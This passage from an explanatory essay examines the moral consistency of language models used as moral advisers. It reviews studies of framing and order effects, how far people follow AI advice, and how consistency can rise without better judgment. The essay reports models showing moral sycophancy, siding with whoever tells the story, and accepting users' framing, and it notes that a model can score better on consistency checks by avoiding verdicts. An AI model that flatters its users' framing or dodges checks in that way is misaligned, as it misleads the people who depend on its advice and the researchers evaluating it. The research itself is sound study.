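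The advice also changed over time. GPT-4o said yes to the original question about Switch 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, although the model version and question were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software around the model, possibly its safety filters. A trial lasting several weeks could therefore test a different adviser at the end than at the start. The study covered only OpenAI's models, all older than those Huang tested.

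### Shifting for reasons that may be good

Not every shift in an AI's answer is a fault. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. They then changed the context by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. They tested 22 models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini, with reasoning turned off.

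Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 points. Most models shifted most when the text spelled out the benefits. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3). The survey was small and these figures are close together, so a larger survey might rank them differently.

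If the AI's sensitivities carry over into its advice, people who follow that advice will become a little more responsive to benefits and a little less responsive to relationships. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much family ties should count, which a test of framing effects can't settle. Spelling out benefits and describing suffering are closer to framing than changing the relationship is, since Sauter and Schirmer tried to keep the outcomes fixed and change only the emphasis. A trial could include both kinds of change and score them separately.

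A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether it shifted in the same way they did. So a developer can't find a model with stable judgments by picking the one whose verdicts are most like people's.

### How far people follow moral advice

The third step of the path has been studied for longer. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice still influenced people's judgments, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much. ChatGPT has since become more reluctant to take sides on that question, but Himmelreich's results suggest that a model's reluctance can depend on how the user asks.

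Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026) found no meaningful difference, across four studies, in how far people followed advice from AI and advice from humans. In the first study, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to keep to moral rules made people more likely to do so, while advice to maximise benefits had little effect. In the second, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people's decisions.

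In the third study, participants saw advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When both gave utilitarian advice about a high-stakes dilemma, the odds of a utilitarian decision were about 8.4 times the baseline. If half of participants chose the utilitarian option at baseline, that would raise the share to 89%. In everyday dilemmas, selfish advice from both multiplied the odds of a selfish decision by about 5.7. When the two advisers disagreed, people followed each about half the time. They tended to follow whichever adviser they rated as more helpful, but Wolff notes that they may have rated it that way because it agreed with them.

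The fourth study showed people advice after they had made a decision. Advice that opposed their first choice made their decisions substantially less stable, especially if that choice was utilitarian in a dilemma about sacrifice. Deciding before consulting the AI therefore gives people little protection from its influence.

These results suggest that w changes with what the advice recommends, how serious the dilemma is, and whether a second adviser agrees. Wolff's participants were mostly educated people interested in psychology, including students who took part for course credit. Because Wolff decided which advice each person saw, the studies show how far people follow an AI's recommendation but not how often a different wording would have reversed that recommendation.

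### Ways to block the path

One remedy is to have the AI restate the case in both wordings before it answers. A user who writes about the 200 people a programme will save would then also read that 400 will die. If this reduced the AI gap to zero, the aided gap in the earlier example would be 12 points, because the human gap of 20 would keep its 60% weight. If reading both versions also cut the human gap to 15, the aided gap would be 9. A smaller human gap is plausible, because people in *Fallible but improvable* became more consistent when they saw paired cases together.

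None of the studies described here tested this design, so they don't show whether it would stop the model's answer from depending on which version the user wrote. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten forum posts and judged that all preserved the central conflict, which is some evidence that an AI can write the second version.

Another design would put each version to the model in a separate conversation, so that its first answer can't influence its second, and then compare the answers. Averaging them cancels a bias that is equally strong in opposite directions, and Huang used this method to recover a model's underlying leaning from pairs of yes-no questions. The aid could also show the user both answers when they conflict. In Wolff's third study, conflicting advice had no clear effect overall, which hints that the user would be left with roughly her own judgment and her own 20-point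 gap. That is worse than the 12-point gap she would have with a perfectly steady AI but better than the 28-point gap she would have with an unsteady one. She would also learn that this AI's answer to her question depends on the wording.

Telling the AI to be objective is simpler but may not work. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded scenarios and options from four fields, including law and medical triage, changing the values, time horizon or vividness of the description but not the facts. Three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) changed 22% to 32% of their decisions. These rates are closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would see, because the researchers designed the rewrites to favour whichever option the model had rejected.

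When Hwang and colleagues instructed the models to evaluate objectively, the rate rose to between 51% and 53%. Asking them to reason step by step also raised it. Two unrelated coin tosses would produce a rate near 50%, so the instructions may have made the answers erratic rather than more sensitive to framing in particular. Altering the models' internal calculations, by strengthening a direction associated with their stated values and removing directions associated with urgency and vividness, lowered the rate to between 13% and 21%. This requires access to a model's internals, which users and most companies that build on another firm's model don't have.

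Rewriting every case in neutral language before the AI judges it would at least give all users the same style of description. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person versions, which were meant to be neutral, changed 27.3% of verdicts, and nobody can say whether the original or the neutral versions led to better verdicts. A rewrite that removes a user's slant may also remove facts she had good reason to stress.

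An aid that only asks questions gives the user no verdict to average in, so the formula doesn't apply. But its questions could still depend on her wording. It might ask about the survivors if she describes a programme by the lives it saves, and about the dead if she describes it by the deaths. She would then think longer about what she had already noticed. A researcher could check for this by giving the aid both versions of a case and comparing its questions before recruiting anyone to answer them.

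## How people can become consistent without reasoning better

A steady AI adviser is one of several things that can reduce conflicts between a person's judgments without improving their reasoning, and a trial needs different checks to detect them.

### Following a fixed rule

Someone who decides always to save the larger number will approve of both Switch and Push in either order, and someone who decides never to kill will condemn both. Neither shows an order effect, but they disagree about every case in which one person must die to save several. On ten such cases, both would score perfectly for consistency, but if the cases have right answers, the two would make at least ten mistakes between them.

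A simple rule can even make decisions worse while making them more consistent. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, a philosophy paper, illustrates this with a choice between three cars:

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car has consistent preferences, but she ends up with a one-star car to save $1,200. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and lets safety decide. She prefers car A to car B and B to C for safety, but she prefers C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper, so her preferences are circular. The paper argues that people with limited time and attention often have to choose between more coherent strategies and ones that work better. Similarly, someone who weighs consent, intention and the number of deaths may contradict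 herself more often than someone who considers only the number of deaths.

A researcher can detect a crude rule, such as always saving the larger number, by including pairs of cases that ought to get different ratings because they differ in something the rule ignores. For example, a pair might describe two ways of saving the same five people, one in which a bystander loses both legs and one in which no one is harmed. Anyone who only counts lives will rate them the same, though the first is worse according to nearly every moral theory. Pushing a man to save five people and pushing him to save nobody would not work as a pair, because someone following the rule would also rate those two differently.

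Someone who counts every kind of harm will pass this check and still approve of Push. No uncontroversial pair can show that she is wrong, because philosophers disagree about whether she is.

### Adopting the AI's answer

People give AI advice considerable weight, so an AI that always recommends the same thing will make its users more consistent whatever it recommends. Suppose users start with the order effect that Lanteri and colleagues found for Switch and give an adviser's verdict a weight of 0.4:

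| | Approve of Switch when it comes first | Approve of Switch after Push | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 94% | 78% | 16 points |
| Adviser that always approves | 96.4% | 86.8% | 9.6 points |
| Adviser that always disapproves | 56.4% | 46.8% | 9.6 points |

Both advisers reduce the order effect by 40%, although they give opposite advice and would give it about any case at all.

A trial can detect deference by randomly assigning people to versions of the aid with opposing views, as Lyu and colleagues did with their two versions of GPT-4o. In the example, the two groups' approval rates differ by 40 points, which is the weight users gave the advice. If the groups became equally consistent and still gave similar verdicts, deference could not explain much of the gain in consistency. The same design works for an aid that only asks questions, if one version asks mainly about the survivors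 and the other mainly about the victim.

A large difference between the groups could mean that users copied the AI thoughtlessly, or that each version persuaded its users with decent arguments. Retesting people on new cases without the AI helps to separate these explanations. If users were only copying, their order effect should return. If it stays small while the groups remain far apart, they have probably learned opposing rules, which make each group consistent but can't both be right.

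### Ignoring differences and avoiding verdicts

People can also become more consistent by taking less into account. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, Mr Polite is passed a fruit basket with one apple in it, and he takes nothing because he doesn't want to take the last one. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. His choice breaks a standard rule of consistency, which says that adding an option should not change someone's preference between the others. He could follow the rule by ignoring manners and taking an apple in both cases.

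Scoring two kinds of pairs separately, like the two parts of the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, would reveal this sort of improvement. Suppose a trial uses ten pairs of morally equivalent cases and ten pairs of cases that clearly ought to get different ratings. Without the aid, someone rates six of the equivalent pairs alike and nine of the other pairs differently. With the aid, she rates all ten equivalent pairs alike but only four of the others differently. Her consistency is now perfect, but her correct comparisons have fallen from 15 to 14.

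People can also avoid contradicting themselves by giving no verdict. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) describes this problem for language models. If a check applies only when a model gives a certain kind of answer, the model can lower its overall rate of violations by avoiding that answer. The paper therefore also reports the violation rate among only the examples where the check applies.

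Suppose someone contradicts herself on 6 of 20 pairs. After an aid encourages caution, she answers "it depends" on ten pairs and contradicts herself on three of the other ten. Her rate has fallen from 30% to 15% of all pairs, but it is still 30% of the pairs she judged. Declining to judge may be wise, especially in hard cases, but it is not the same as judging consistently. A trial should report both rates and the number of pairs left unjudged. Even the rate among judged pairs will make her look more consistent than she is if she declines only the pairs on which she would have contradicted herself.

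### Changing the better verdict

Suppose a manager thinks it fair to dismiss one employee for repeated lateness but unfair to dismiss another whose file is identical except for the name. An aid points out the conflict. She can resolve it by keeping both employees or by dismissing both, and her consistency score improves equally either way. If dismissal is too harsh and she dismisses both, the aid has led her to make two unfair decisions instead of one.

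These outcomes get the same score, but her reasons might show which one occurred. A researcher could take the aid away and ask her why she changed one verdict and kept the other. "So that they match" doesn't explain her choice, because changing the other verdict would also have made them match. "Nobody had warned either of them" is a reason to keep both people. Independent readers who don't know whether she used an aid could then judge whether her reason supports the verdict she chose.

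The reasons people give for their answers are imperfect evidence of how they reasoned, because people can invent reasons afterwards or get them from an AI. Asking people beforehand what they think matters would make it easier to spot reasons that appeared only after they made their answers consistent. A weak explanation also doesn't prove that someone had no good reason.

### Repeating the first answer

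The easiest way to look consistent is to remember an earlier answer and repeat it. If the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had then seen the other wording, recognised the disease problem and repeated their answers, each would have scored as perfectly consistent. But the two groups would still have been 50 percentage points apart on both wordings, so the framing effect would have been just as large.

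An AI aid could make users more consistent without improving their reasoning by reminding them of their earlier verdicts. Researchers can detect this by checking whether people who started with different versions of a question end up with similar answers.

Another check is to introduce a kind of variation that people haven't met before. In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper, Zhou, Guo and colleagues show why testing only one kind of variation isn't enough. When a dilemma had no clear answer, an older model, Llama-2-13b, tended to pick whichever answer was labelled B. If the researchers reordered the answers but kept their labels, the model picked the same answer and looked consistent. If they swapped the labels, it still picked B and so reversed its verdict. The model's scores on two such tests differed by almost 80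 points.

A trial with people could let the aid help them with changes of wording and then test them on changes of order, or on a case with new names a week later. Researchers could also search for variants that produce inconsistent answers instead of choosing variants at random. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that a strong engine would evaluate inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many failures as a random search did.

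### A model that became decisive but pliable

The clearest example of consistency improving while judgment does not is the language model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained for *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They hoped that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge well. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. It then compared every pair in both orders and chose the better argument. A preference that depended on the order counted as a tie. The winning answers earned the reward.

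Training made the model more decisive. It used words such as "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, whichever theory it was arguing from. The researchers then tested it on moral questions that it had not seen in training. They also tried a much cheaper method, which was to leave the original model untrained and put four sample answers in its instructions:

| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four sample answers |
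|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Moral sycophancy here means that the model sides with whoever tells the story, even if that means siding with both parties to the same conflict. This is a form of inconsistency, and training barely changed it. If the test had only swapped the options, the model would have appeared to become twice as reliable.

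The sample answers produced the steadiest verdicts under swapping, but also by far the greatest readiness to accept the user's framing. They led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. The trained model's steadiness did not carry over to other tasks. When it picked the better of two arguments written by people, its choice depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

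The model itself scored how far its replies accepted the framing, which is a weak measure, but a larger model that scored the same replies also found an increase. The researchers trained one small model once with each of three versions of the method, and the same pattern appeared every time, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. No people took part, and training a model by repeated reward is very different from talking to an aid for a few minutes. The study shows that a model's order effects can shrink while its other weaknesses stay the same or grow, but it only suggests that this could happen to people.

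People who consult such a model would get confident advice that stayed the same when the options were reordered but tended to accept their description of the problem. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide this risk.

### Whether verdicts add up to a ranking

A person or model can also be inconsistent across three or more cases. If lying is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than breaking a promise, then lying should be worse than breaking a promise. This property is called transitivity. Without it, no one could rank the three acts from worst to least bad.

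In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two briefly described violations was worse. Each description showed a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, for a total of 60 sets of judgments.

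In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's choice at least half the time in every pair. That figure was at least 90% in only 8 sets. Only 13 sets were consistent with a model switching between several rankings, which is a less demanding test in some ways. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or changed how the judgments failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

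Averaging hid these problems. When the researchers pooled each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of the four, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. This invented example shows how that can happen:

| Chance of calling the first violation worse | One order | Reverse order | Average |
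|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rather than unfairness | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Unfairness rather than disloyalty | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Disloyalty rather than harm | 60% | 10% | 35% |

In each order the model's preferences are circular, but averaged over both orders they rank harm worst, unfairness next and disloyalty last. A trial that averaged each person's ratings over both orders before checking them for consistency could miss this kind of inconsistency.

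Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes and used the probabilities of the first word of each answer, so the results may not hold for models that reason first. They also stress that a ranking is necessary for weighing moral values but does not prove that any weighing took place. For example, someone who always ranked disloyalty above murder would pass the strictest version of the test.

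### Whether coherence goes with accuracy

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much coherence matters. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) distinguishes coherence from correspondence, the fit between a judgment and the facts. In this research, whether people look competent depends on which standard a researcher chooses.

Arkes and colleagues argue that coherence alone is a poor standard. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does has coherent beliefs. They cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because a similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV does cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two figures add up to more than 100%, but her beliefs are much closer to the truth.

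Arkes and colleagues also cite a study of 125 academics, almost all economists, who estimated various probabilities about a screening test for prostate cancer. The correlation between how consistent a person's estimates were and how well they matched the medical evidence was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that framing effects harm people and found only a few negotiation studies with indirect measures. They acknowledge that few researchers have looked, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that framing effects are harmless.

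Consistency and accuracy are more closely connected in some other fields. Among the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent forecasters were much more accurate. Fluri and colleagues found that giving a chess engine eight times as much search, which makes it play better, cut its inconsistent evaluations by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. One study of economists can't establish that consistency and accuracy are generally unrelated, but it does show that a trial can't assume they are connected. In ethics nobody can measure the correlation, because we have no answer key to check accuracy against.

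Defenders of coherence can reply that a conflict still proves something is wrong. In one example, two graders, one of them GPT-4, sorted 25 pairs of chatbot answers by whether the first was better, the second was better, or they were tied. Without an answer key, Corrada-Emmanuel proved from the number of times each grader used each label that at least one of them got no more than about 46% right on at least one label. GPT-4's true accuracy on ties was about 14%, so the problem was real and much worse than the proof showed.

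A second reply is that some repairs are guaranteed to help. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* mentions arguments of this kind, known as accuracy-dominance arguments. Suppose someone is 70% sure that an act is wrong under one wording and 50% sure under another. We can score each figure as the Brier score does, taking the truth as 100% if the act is wrong and 0% if it isn't, and add the results:

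| | Error if the act is wrong | Error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Moves both to 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Moves both to 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Moves both to 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Splitting the difference between her two original answers reduces her error whether or not the act is wrong, while adopting either answer reduces it in one case and increases it in the other. But the guaranteed gain is small, and it requires that the question have a right answer. Someone who must say yes or no, like the manager deciding whether to dismiss an employee, also cannot split the difference.

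Consistency can also matter for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Arkes and colleagues argue that courts should be consistent because people with the same evidence against them deserve equal treatment. In one experiment, 127 law students read about rape cases with DNA evidence. When the case files gave the reliability of the test as probabilities, 55% convicted. When the files said how many people in every 100,000 would match by chance, 33% did. Using either format in every court would treat defendants more equally. The choice between them was easy here because the chance that the defendant had left the DNA has a correct value, which 1% of the students worked out from the probabilities and 44% from the counts.
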